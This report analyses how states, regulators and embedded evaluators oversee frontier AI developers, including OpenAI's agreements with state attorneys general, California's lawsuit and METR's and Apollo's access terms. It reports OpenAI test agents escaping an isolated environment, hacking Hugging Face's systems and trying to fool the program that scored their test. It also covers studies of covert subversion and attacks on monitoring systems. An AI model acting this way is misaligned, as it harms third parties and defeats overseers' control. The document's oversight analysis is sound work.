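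OpenAI's recapitalization plan gave two attorneys general a say. Delaware's Attorney General represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, which for OpenAI means all of humanity (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). California's Attorney General supervises charitable assets held in the state. Kathy Jennings of Delaware opened a review in October 2024, hired independent lawyers and financial advisers, and worked with Rob Bonta of California.

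Other opponents could only send petitions and letters. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, foundations and labour leaders petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI replied in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition contained "serious misconceptions". The consumer group Public Citizen asked both attorneys general to reject the plan in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*.

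After pressure from Jennings and Bonta, OpenAI announced in 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control of the business. This was its largest concession, and it came before OpenAI signed anything. The states still had to decide whether to let it convert the for-profit company into a public benefit corporation, which has shareholders but requires its directors to also consider a stated public purpose. Fortune (2025) described Delaware's decision not to object as a critical regulatory hurdle.

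In the California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October, Bonta agreed not to object to OpenAI's restructuring as long as the company's information was accurate and complete. He gave up less than the opponents at Comanche Peak or Los Alamos did, because the memorandum does not affect any other litigation and he expressly waived no rights. Delaware issued its statement of no objection the next day, on similar conditions.

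### What the states obtained

| Subject | OpenAI's promise | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The nonprofit appoints the for-profit company's directors and can remove them | The nonprofit's board can choose to give up the shares that carry this power |
| Safety decisions | Directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits | OpenAI has not publicly defined which decisions count |
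| Stopping a release | The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require fixes or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it | The committee consists of OpenAI's own part-time board members |
| Notice | California gets at least 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to certain corporate changes | Model releases and safety incidents do not trigger this notice |
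| Information | Senior executives will meet California's office quarterly, and a nonprofit board committee will do so twice a year | California gets no right to inspect systems or choose staff to interview |
| Outside experts | California can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense | They can review only the changes that require 21 days' notice |
| Publication | The for-profit company reports publicly on its mission at least once a year | OpenAI writes the report |

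On paper, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more power than any other monitor described so far, because it can stop a product. CASE and the Diablo Canyon committee could not order anything. The OpenAI committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the nonprofit's board, but he can attend the for-profit company's board meetings and receives whatever its directors receive. However, the committee is part of OpenAI, and the states do not choose its members or have an observer on it.

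The expert clause is the closest thing to the paid monitoring in the nuclear settlements, but it does not cover the technical work of detecting a dangerous model. California could use it to hire a banker to study a change of control, but not to send an engineer to examine the environment in which OpenAI tests its models.

The memorandum also mixes safety with the state's economic interests. In the first term, OpenAI promises to keep its headquarters in California, subject to its directors' legal duties. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites an August 2026 report that found California had attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital that year, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. An attorney general who wants a company to stay has a reason not to push it too hard, though the later lawsuit suggests that this did not stop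 Bonta.

### Who can enforce the promises

California can take a dispute over the memorandum to the San Francisco Superior Court. Neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent, which is better than CASE's five-year term. However, the memorandum sets no penalties, so the state would have to persuade a judge to order compliance. The nonprofit is the only OpenAI party named, although many of the promises concern the for-profit company, so California may have to rely on the nonprofit to make its subsidiary comply.

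If OpenAI withheld important facts, Bonta's promise not to object would no longer hold. But OpenAI has completed the restructuring, and undoing it would be much harder than blocking it would have been. Massachusetts had the same difficulty at Pilgrim, where it was challenging a sale that had already closed.

Delaware's announcement lists the commitments and promises Jennings advance notice of significant governance changes, but it mentions no penalties and no court to hear disputes. She could still use her general powers over Delaware nonprofits. Public Citizen and the other groups that objected are not parties to either agreement and probably cannot enforce them.

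The best public account of compliance comes from Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that considers the restructuring a major loss for the public. It found some evidence that the safety committee was working. Kolter had testified in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed, that its requests for information had caused other delays, and that nobody had pushed back. His testimony partly answers the objection of Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. A licensing hearing might have produced similar sworn testimony.

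The group also found reasons for concern. OpenAI had until late October 2026 to name a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board. By September it had added two directors who serve on both boards, but had not filled that seat. The group found no public sign that the safety committee had its own staff, and OpenAI had not published the contract that gives the committee its approval right. The committee may have staff that an opponent could not find through public evidence, but without staff, a part-time committee would struggle to check thousands of automated tests.

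### California goes to court

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bonta opened an investigation in September and, on 16 November, sued both the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, and the for-profit company. He filed in the San Francisco Superior Court, the court named in the memorandum.

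The state makes two claims, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026):

- **Unfair competition.** OpenAI allegedly misled people about the safety of its testing and allowed its agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission.
- **Public nuisance.** Unsafe testing allegedly puts a large number of people at risk, and the potential harm outweighs the testing's social value.

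Neither claim is for breach of the memorandum, so Bonta relied on powers that he had kept in 2025.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure counts incidents the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications.

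If the allegation is true, a year of promised meetings and "timely information" did not give California the facts it wanted about safety incidents. That would support writing a specific duty to report incidents into any future agreement, since a company can attend every meeting and still disclose little.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He said the company had strengthened its safeguards, published technical and independent reports, and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Along with the suit, the office invited anyone with relevant information to come forward.

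California wants civil penalties, the return of money or property gained through unfair competition, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and court orders that would change OpenAI's practices. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the suit would force the company to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments.

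The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The total depends almost entirely on what the court counts as a violation:

- 80 incidents × 2 defendants × $2,500 = $400,000
- 1 million misled customers × 2 defendants × $2,500 = $5 billion

The first figure would mean little to a company of OpenAI's size. California courts have sometimes counted violations by the number of people who received a misleading statement, so the total could be much larger. But the judge can set a penalty below the $2,500 maximum for each violation.

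No court had ruled on either claim when the suit was filed, and no later ruling appears to have been reported. If California proves its case, the judge could order specific safeguards. The judge could probably also order outside monitoring, since the unfair competition law allows the more drastic step of appointing a receiver to take charge of property or operations. If the parties agreed on terms at any stage, the judge could enter them as a judgment, known as a consent decree, which California could bring back to the same court.

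Such a judgment would still need its own penalties. Under section 17207 of the state's Business and Professions Code, intentionally violating an injunction carries a penalty of up to $6,000, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. A year of violations would therefore cost at most about $2.2 million (365 × $6,000), less than one day of delay cost TU Electric in the 1980s. The threat of contempt would matter more than the statutory penalty.

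### The other states and the Federal Trade Commission

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026, seeking civil penalties and, among other changes, an order barring the company from collecting certain data from children under 13 without parental consent (Bloomberg Law, *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns*, 2026). On 14 October, eight more attorneys general sued, each in their own state's courts. They allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that endangered children and other vulnerable users (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026). OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it. No judgment or settlement in these cases appears to have been announced by early December.

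Courts in these states could order changes to how OpenAI designs and markets ChatGPT, impose penalties, or approve an agreed judgment. These cases concern a product that people already use, so the most natural remedies would not give anyone access to unreleased models. One advantage of the separate filings is that each state can settle its own case without closing the others, so no state has to depend on an ally as CFUR depended on CASE.

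Some attorneys general have also taken an interest in the testing of unreleased models. A coalition demanded information from OpenAI about the July incident, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office. Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. A demand letter or an investigation gives a company a reason to talk, but officials can't offer to drop a lawsuit until one has been filed.

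An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The FTC can demand documents and testimony during an investigation, but it cannot yet order a company to change anything. If it found a violation and the company agreed to terms, the commissioners could publish a consent order for 30 days of public comment and then approve it. No complaint or proposed order appears to have followed so far.

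Facebook paid a $5 billion penalty over the alleged breach of its 2012 order, so an AI developer under a similar order would have a strong reason to keep its promises. However, the agency might first have to accept weak terms, and Facebook's penalty came seven years after its order.

### The European route

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, lets the European Commission bargain with a developer without a hearing or lawsuit. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer of general-purpose models to comply with its duties under the Act, to reduce a serious systemic risk that an evaluation has found, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Before the Commission makes such a request, its AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer.

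If, during the dialogue, a developer whose model poses systemic risk offers measures to reduce that risk, the Commission may issue a decision that makes the commitments binding and declares that there are no further grounds for action. The developer avoids a formal demand and possibly a dispute over whether it broke the law, and the Commission gets its safeguards without having to win that dispute.

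The Commission also has better access than a typical opponent in a nuclear case. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access to the source code. Article 93 mentions only measures to reduce risk, not a continuing monitor. A developer could still offer outside review as one of those measures, and the Commission could then make the offer binding.

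The Commission can fine a company that refuses a measure it has requested up to 3 percent of the company's annual worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. For a developer with €30 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €900 million. A restriction on selling the model in the European Union could cost the developer even more.

It is less clear how the Commission could enforce a binding commitment. Article 101, which sets out when the Commission can impose fines, covers failure to comply with a measure the Commission requested under Article 93. Unlike EU competition law, it does not separately list breach of a commitment the developer offered. The Commission could argue that a binding commitment counts as a requested measure, or reopen the matter and request the measure formally, but a developer would have some grounds to object.

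Competition law also gives outsiders a larger role. Before the Commission accepts commitments in a competition case, it must publish a summary and allow at least a month for comments. It did this with Amazon's commitments about its marketplace, which it made binding in December 2022 with an independent trustee to monitor them. Article 93 requires no public comment. Companies that build products on a model can complain to the AI Office, but neither they nor the public are parties to the dialogue. The Commission could still invite comments, and it would learn more about the risks by doing so.

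These enforcement powers have applied only since 2 August 2026. No decision making an AI developer's commitments binding appears to have been published.

### Which leverage is strongest

The table ranks these sources of leverage by what the developer could lose and whether someone can return to enforce a bargain.

| Rank | Source of leverage | What the developer could lose | Who can return to enforce |
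|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | California's lawsuit | Freedom to test models as it likes, profits and penalties | The Attorney General, before the same court |
| 2 | Commitments under the AI Act | Access to the EU market and up to 3 percent of turnover | The European Commission |
| 3 | Supervision of OpenAI's nonprofit | Freedom to change its ownership and control on schedule | The attorneys general of California and Delaware |
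| 4 | Other states' suits over ChatGPT | Penalties and control over product design | Each state, in its own courts |
| 5 | The FTC inquiry | Little yet, but a consent order could last for decades | The FTC |
| 6 | Proposed US licensing | The right to deploy a model | Nobody, until Congress passes a law |

California's suit ranks first because it concerns the testing of unreleased models and is already before a judge. But public nuisance is an unusual way to challenge software testing, and if the court dismissed both claims, the AI Act would be the strongest source of leverage. The Act also covers every developer that sells a sufficiently powerful model in Europe, while the California case binds only OpenAI.

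The states' supervision of the nonprofit would have ranked first in 2025, when OpenAI still needed them not to object, and it could become more valuable again. Not For Private Gain cites reports that OpenAI plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. If the sale involved a change of control or weakened the nonprofit's special shares, California would get its 21 days' notice and could pay experts with the nonprofit's money. A challenge just before a share sale would worry OpenAI much as a hearing worried TU Electric when its reactor was nearly ready. But 21 days is less time than CFUR thought it needed to prepare a case it already knew well, and the memorandum doesn't give California a veto. This leverage also depends on OpenAI's unusual structure, because an attorney general has no comparable objection to raise against a developer that no charity controls.

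Purely voluntary arrangements, such as the White House accord of September 2026 and developers' offers to admit outside evaluators, are weaker than any of the powers already in force because no outsider can make a company keep them.

All of these powers belong to governments. A citizens' group can petition an attorney general or complain to a regulator, but unlike CASE, it has nothing of its own to give up in a bargain. Private plaintiffs are the main exception. If an AI agent damaged a company's systems, the company could sue the developer and ask for continuing outside review as part of a settlement. But it could just as easily accept money and a confidentiality clause, and the public would have no say.

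## What access do outside evaluators have inside AI companies?

By the end of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both let outside researchers work inside their companies under contracts that no law or court required. These embedded evaluators, whom OpenAI calls assessors, have access to some of each company's systems and staff. Nobody gave up a hearing or a lawsuit in exchange for this access. OpenAI announced its agreements on 16 November, the day California sued it, but nothing suggests that the state bargained for them.

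OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. These tests mainly show how a model behaves when given a task. An evaluator embedded in a company may also see how the company trained the model, how its staff use unreleased versions, and what its safeguards missed.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given inside access to six people from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley that studies whether humans could lose control of AI systems. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, they have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), citing the company's post, reports that employees can share information with them as they would with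 a colleague who works on the same risks.

The agreement excludes customer data, legally privileged information and details of a model's architecture (its internal design). The first two exclusions are ordinary, but the third could matter for safety. Many current models write out their reasoning in readable text before they answer, and developers check this text for signs of bad behaviour. A new architecture could make it harder to read. METR might notice the change when it tests a finished model, but it could not examine the design beforehand.

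Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can redact defined kinds of information. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. METR said its report would describe the scope, access and other limits of its work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

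How much Anthropic can redact depends on which categories of information the right covers. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, lists the same three subjects that METR is already not supposed to see. If those are the only grounds, Anthropic could remove very little of what METR finds. But Anthropic has also said publicly that information about its computing power and training is commercially sensitive, and METR's conclusions will often rest on that information. None of the published accounts mentions an arbitrator who could overrule a redaction, as one could at Diablo Canyon, so METR's only recourse is to complain publicly.

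METR holds the highest of three tiers that Anthropic has set up for evaluators:

| Tier | Access | Publication | Who is in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can object publicly | Nobody that Anthropic has named |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

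SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access and freedom afterwards. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, on model evaluations and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). Anthropic has not said publicly which tier Faculty will join. Its talks with other organizations, including Hugging Face, were at an early stage.

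Anthropic set out four conditions for evaluators of its most advanced models: expertise, financial and operational independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish without prior restrictions. The first tier doesn't meet the last condition, because Anthropic can refuse to let SecureBio publish. There is a reasonable case for starting a new evaluator on a small job, but an evaluator that hopes to move to a higher tier has a reason to keep its first report mild.

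Anthropic compared its scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The daily work may well be similar, but bank examiners work for an agency with legal powers, and the bank cannot end the arrangement. METR, which Anthropic chose as its evaluator, has no such powers.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI described its agreements in the post "Our first phase of embedded assessments". Depending on the project, the assessors can use some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers have. These include saved versions of models from different points in training, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the post and the assessors' statements at length.

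**Apollo Research** has the most detailed published terms. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. It will test four claims:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers.
- Strong tests and deliberate provocation do not produce subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them.
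- The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. (In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards.) METR can sample saved models, records of what they did in training, and alerts from OpenAI's monitors. It sets its own priorities within that one run. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on a test of the monitors.

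**Goodfire** specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. It will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work, which seems fair, though it may still make the models safer. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

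**Transluce**, another research lab, has access only to models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and the other on evaluations, internal use and detectability. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a finding to be removed just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

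Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell its team unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer says that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo can report this if the logs confirm it. If Apollo has no logs and OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined and that this limits its conclusions. The rule keeps rumours and honest mistakes out of the report, but it also gives OpenAI control over employees' accounts, the kind of evidence that first exposed the faulty pipe supports at Comanche Peak.

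### How far the terms fall short of Altman's pledge

On 12 September, Sam Altman promised to match Anthropic's plan to give outside evaluators employee-like access. OpenAI's November agreements do not provide that access. The company can withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security risks or intellectual property, and it selects the staff Apollo can interview. In many cases it also approves each member of an assessor's team, as Mother Jones reported. The magazine isn't a neutral critic, because its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but its main facts come from the announcements.

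OpenAI's rules on whom assessors can talk to drew some of the sharpest criticism. Assessors can have substantive discussions only with employees on an approved list, and must bring in management before talking to anyone else. They also have no access to the company's internal Slack. These details come from Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, a weak source that relays reporting by NPR. In the same article, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, argued that unrestricted interviews help evaluators find their blind spots. Tomek Korbak, a former OpenAI researcher, said the programme treats auditors as contractors hired for specific tasks.

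OpenAI's spokesperson, Gaby Raila, replied that the industry has no established standards for embedded evaluations. The company expects its relationships with assessors to deepen. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that it has a process for providing statements about what they learn informally.

That reply explains why a first phase might be narrow, but it does not reconcile the terms with the pledge, since Anthropic had agreed to much broader access a month earlier, without industry standards. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, welcomed the choice of assessors and OpenAI acting voluntarily, but concluded that the company had not met Altman's commitment. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed.

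### The dispute over who controls publication

Before either company signed, evaluators had tried to set minimum terms. In September, more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter calling for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, publish assessments promptly, and disclose any redactions and limits on access. It also wanted evaluators to have access to code and infrastructure similar to what an employee studying the same question would have.

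In METR's proposal, private interviews and code access help the evaluator find faults, and disclosure of access limits helps readers interpret a report that finds none. "We found no sabotage" means much less if the company withheld the relevant records. A company could accept this disclosure with almost no risk to its trade secrets, and both companies have largely done so.

Control over what evaluators publish was harder to agree on. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". But on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control in private talks, two people told Reuters (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, The Indian Express). By 8 October, one of them said, Anthropic seemed to have softened its position in talks with some evaluators.

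Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, though it kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions. Reuters had also seen an existing contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such a clause is normal in the technology industry, but it can give the company a veto over publication if the contract defines "confidential" broadly enough.

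The companies have real reasons for secrecy. An evaluator who learns how one developer trains its models could take a job with a competitor. Some safety information would help people misuse a model. Anthropic has also argued that publishing the causes of faster progress would help other developers speed up, which would make the danger worse.

These reasons are much stronger grounds for limiting technical detail than for controlling evaluators' conclusions. An evaluator can report that "the monitor missed a third of our test attacks" without telling a competitor how to build anything. Separating the two is harder when the secret is also the evidence. For example, if a new training method makes models more capable and harder to monitor, an evaluator may be unable to explain the danger without describing the method.

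The companies and evaluators also discussed having company employees watch the embedded teams at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Barring simultaneous work would reduce leaks and do only modest harm if the rule applied to individuals and not to whole organisations, since METR has agreements with both companies. Having employees watch the teams would do more harm, just as having a company lawyer present would in a staff interview.

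Evaluators may hold back even without a formal restriction. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*, and is funded by donations. That removes the payment problem that corrupted the audits in Gujarat. But the companies give METR access and tokens (credits for running their models), and could withdraw both.

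### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the beginning of October. Two of them had helped investigate the July attack on Hugging Face, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

OpenAI suspected three of its researchers of leaking information about its model designs to an outside safety researcher, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and saw that some of them had set their messages to the outside researcher to disappear. A week later, OpenAI dismissed all three.

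The three fired researchers say OpenAI never explained in writing what they had mishandled. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and added that "talking to METR was my job", as quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni denied sharing intellectual property. All three had raised concerns about new model designs whose reasoning people might not be able to monitor, and they believe the company used the leaking allegation as a pretext for firing them.

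OpenAI said its investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reported that the company also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group. OpenAI did not publish details.

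Outsiders can't tell from this which account is right. Disappearing messages are consistent with a leak, but also with ordinary caution by someone who uses Signal. Other employees now know that a colleague whose job included talking to METR lost that job, and they don't know what he did wrong. The three warned of this effect in a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee on 8 October.

They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that the company said it still wanted outside evaluators, and OpenAI signed with METR the following month. But an approved list of contacts makes informal conversations harder and lets management see who is talking to the assessors. A written statement of what employees may share, given to them before the assessors arrive, would protect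 both the company's secrets and the staff. Anthropic's list of excluded subjects comes closer to this.

### What the evaluators have published

Neither METR's new team at Anthropic nor OpenAI's four assessors appear to have published a report by the end of November. The available evidence comes from earlier or separate work, much of which METR did under weaker terms.

The most practical results come from tests of the systems that monitor AI agents inside the companies. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported that one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, had also found new vulnerabilities in a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI. OpenAI redacted some of those findings. That one or two people could find weaknesses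 in three weeks is good evidence that outside testing is worth doing. A list of the weaknesses each company has since fixed would show how much safer the testing made them.

METR has also reviewed the companies' written safety arguments. It published its original review of one section of Anthropic's February risk report alongside an updated version that covered changes it expected Anthropic to make (METR, 2026). For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company then approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

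The investigation of the Hugging Face attack was more difficult. Three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and obtained about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, many of them millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long, as Semafor reported. They received a more complete set only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They found that roughly 700 agents had joined the attacks, as part of a wider effort to fool the program that scored their test.

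OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. The investigators also changed its structure, emphasis and tone after hearing from the company, but they stood by their findings and said nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They admitted that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents had influenced some of their drafting. This unusually candid admission supports Chowdhury's point.

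#### The November report on Anthropic's progress

From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff studied from inside Anthropic whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. They had data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and they interviewed employees. Their report came out on 5 November.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The estimate from Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores was 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but was very unsure of that figure.

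Together, the two main estimates imply that without AI's help, Anthropic would have been improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate. If the old rate was 1 and the new rate is 2, the increase is 1, and AI accounts for about 0.8 of it.

Employees gave a much higher figure. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that, in informal polls, users of the best internal model estimated that AI made them around 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and one person's gain does not speed up a whole company by the same amount. An outside evaluator is useful here because a company that published only the poll would have greatly overstated the effect.

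METR also saw no sign of a major obstacle that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic said it would publish its own analysis of where it stood.

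Readers cannot check most of this because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information for this project, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR acknowledged that the public therefore had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. It published a table of the key evidence it could and could not discuss, according to its summary as translated in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

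Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote, "We redacted a lot". He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would help others go faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). He also said the project was separate from the embedded evaluators, so it does not test the October terms. The first report under those terms will show whether "narrow" redactions remove less of the evidence.

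METR's conclusions remained in its published report. It found that Anthropic was accelerating AI development less than two months after Amodei had called on the industry to slow down, and shortly before a planned public share sale, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* noted. This is some evidence that Anthropic will tolerate an awkward finding. But investors may have welcomed the news of faster progress, so a report of a serious safety failure would be a harder test.

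### What the White House accord adds

On 29 September the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement with President Donald Trump. They promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether a model follows its developers' intentions) and to give oversight staff enough authority to prevent hacking by models. They also accepted independent assessment and agreed that an independent committee of each company's board would review internal reports on the company's controls.

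Nobody can enforce these promises under the accord. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding" and that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors. He left out the Federal Trade Commission, which would be a more natural agency to pursue a company that misled the public about its audits. The commission or a state attorney general might still bring such a case under existing consumer protection law.

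The signatories also left open who may assess a model, what the assessor may see and who controls the report. A company can therefore satisfy the accord with a fairly narrow review. OpenAI presented its November agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the accord and did not mention Altman's broader pledge. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI's claim to have fulfilled the accord was plausible.

### How the terms compare with Comanche Peak

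METR's team at Anthropic probably has better everyday access than CASE had in Texas. But CASE had bargaining power when it negotiated, and used it to get a five-year term, the right to speak publicly and a regulator that had to act on its disputes. Of these, Anthropic has given the AI evaluators something like the right to speak publicly, and OpenAI has given them less.

| Term | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its assessors | TU Electric and CASE |
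|---|---|---|---|
| What the outsiders gave up | Nothing | Nothing | The licensing hearing |
| Who chose the monitor | Anthropic | OpenAI, which in many cases also approves individual team members | CASE was already the opponent, and TU Electric could not dismiss it |
| Access | Similar to internal risk teams, except for customer data, privileged information and model architecture | Selected models, records and systems for each project | Site visits on 48 hours' notice, inspections, audits and a committee seat |
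| Talking to staff | Employees may share as they would with a colleague | Approved employees, and others on request | Workers could bring concerns to CASE |
| Publication | No veto; Anthropic can redact defined categories, and METR can object publicly | Apollo can explain the effect of redactions, but needs confirmation of what employees say | CASE could speak to the press at any time |
| Money | METR takes no payment but receives access and tokens | The same for METR | $150,000 a year, plus $4.5 million for past expenses |
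| Unresolved disputes | METR can criticise redactions in public | Apollo can report how limits affected its work | CASE could take them to NRC staff, who had to act |
| Duration | No end date announced | Four months for Apollo | Five years |

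## Can monitoring keep pace with frontier AI?

CASE monitored the same two reactors for five years, whereas an AI company would replace its product many times during an evaluator's five-year agreement. The nuclear settlements are still useful models for such an agreement, but some of their clauses would stop working within months.

### Where a reactor and an AI model differ

A reactor's design changes slowly, and the operator records the changes. If a monitor finds that a pipe support is sound, the finding usually holds until somebody alters the pipe. An AI developer can change a model, the software around it or the tools it can use at any time. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, so that the finding lapses when any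 assumption stops being true. For example, a finding that a model's agents cannot reach the internet would lapse when the developer gave them a web browser. Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo, so they may be inclined to favour more auditing, but their warning about stale findings is hard to dispute.

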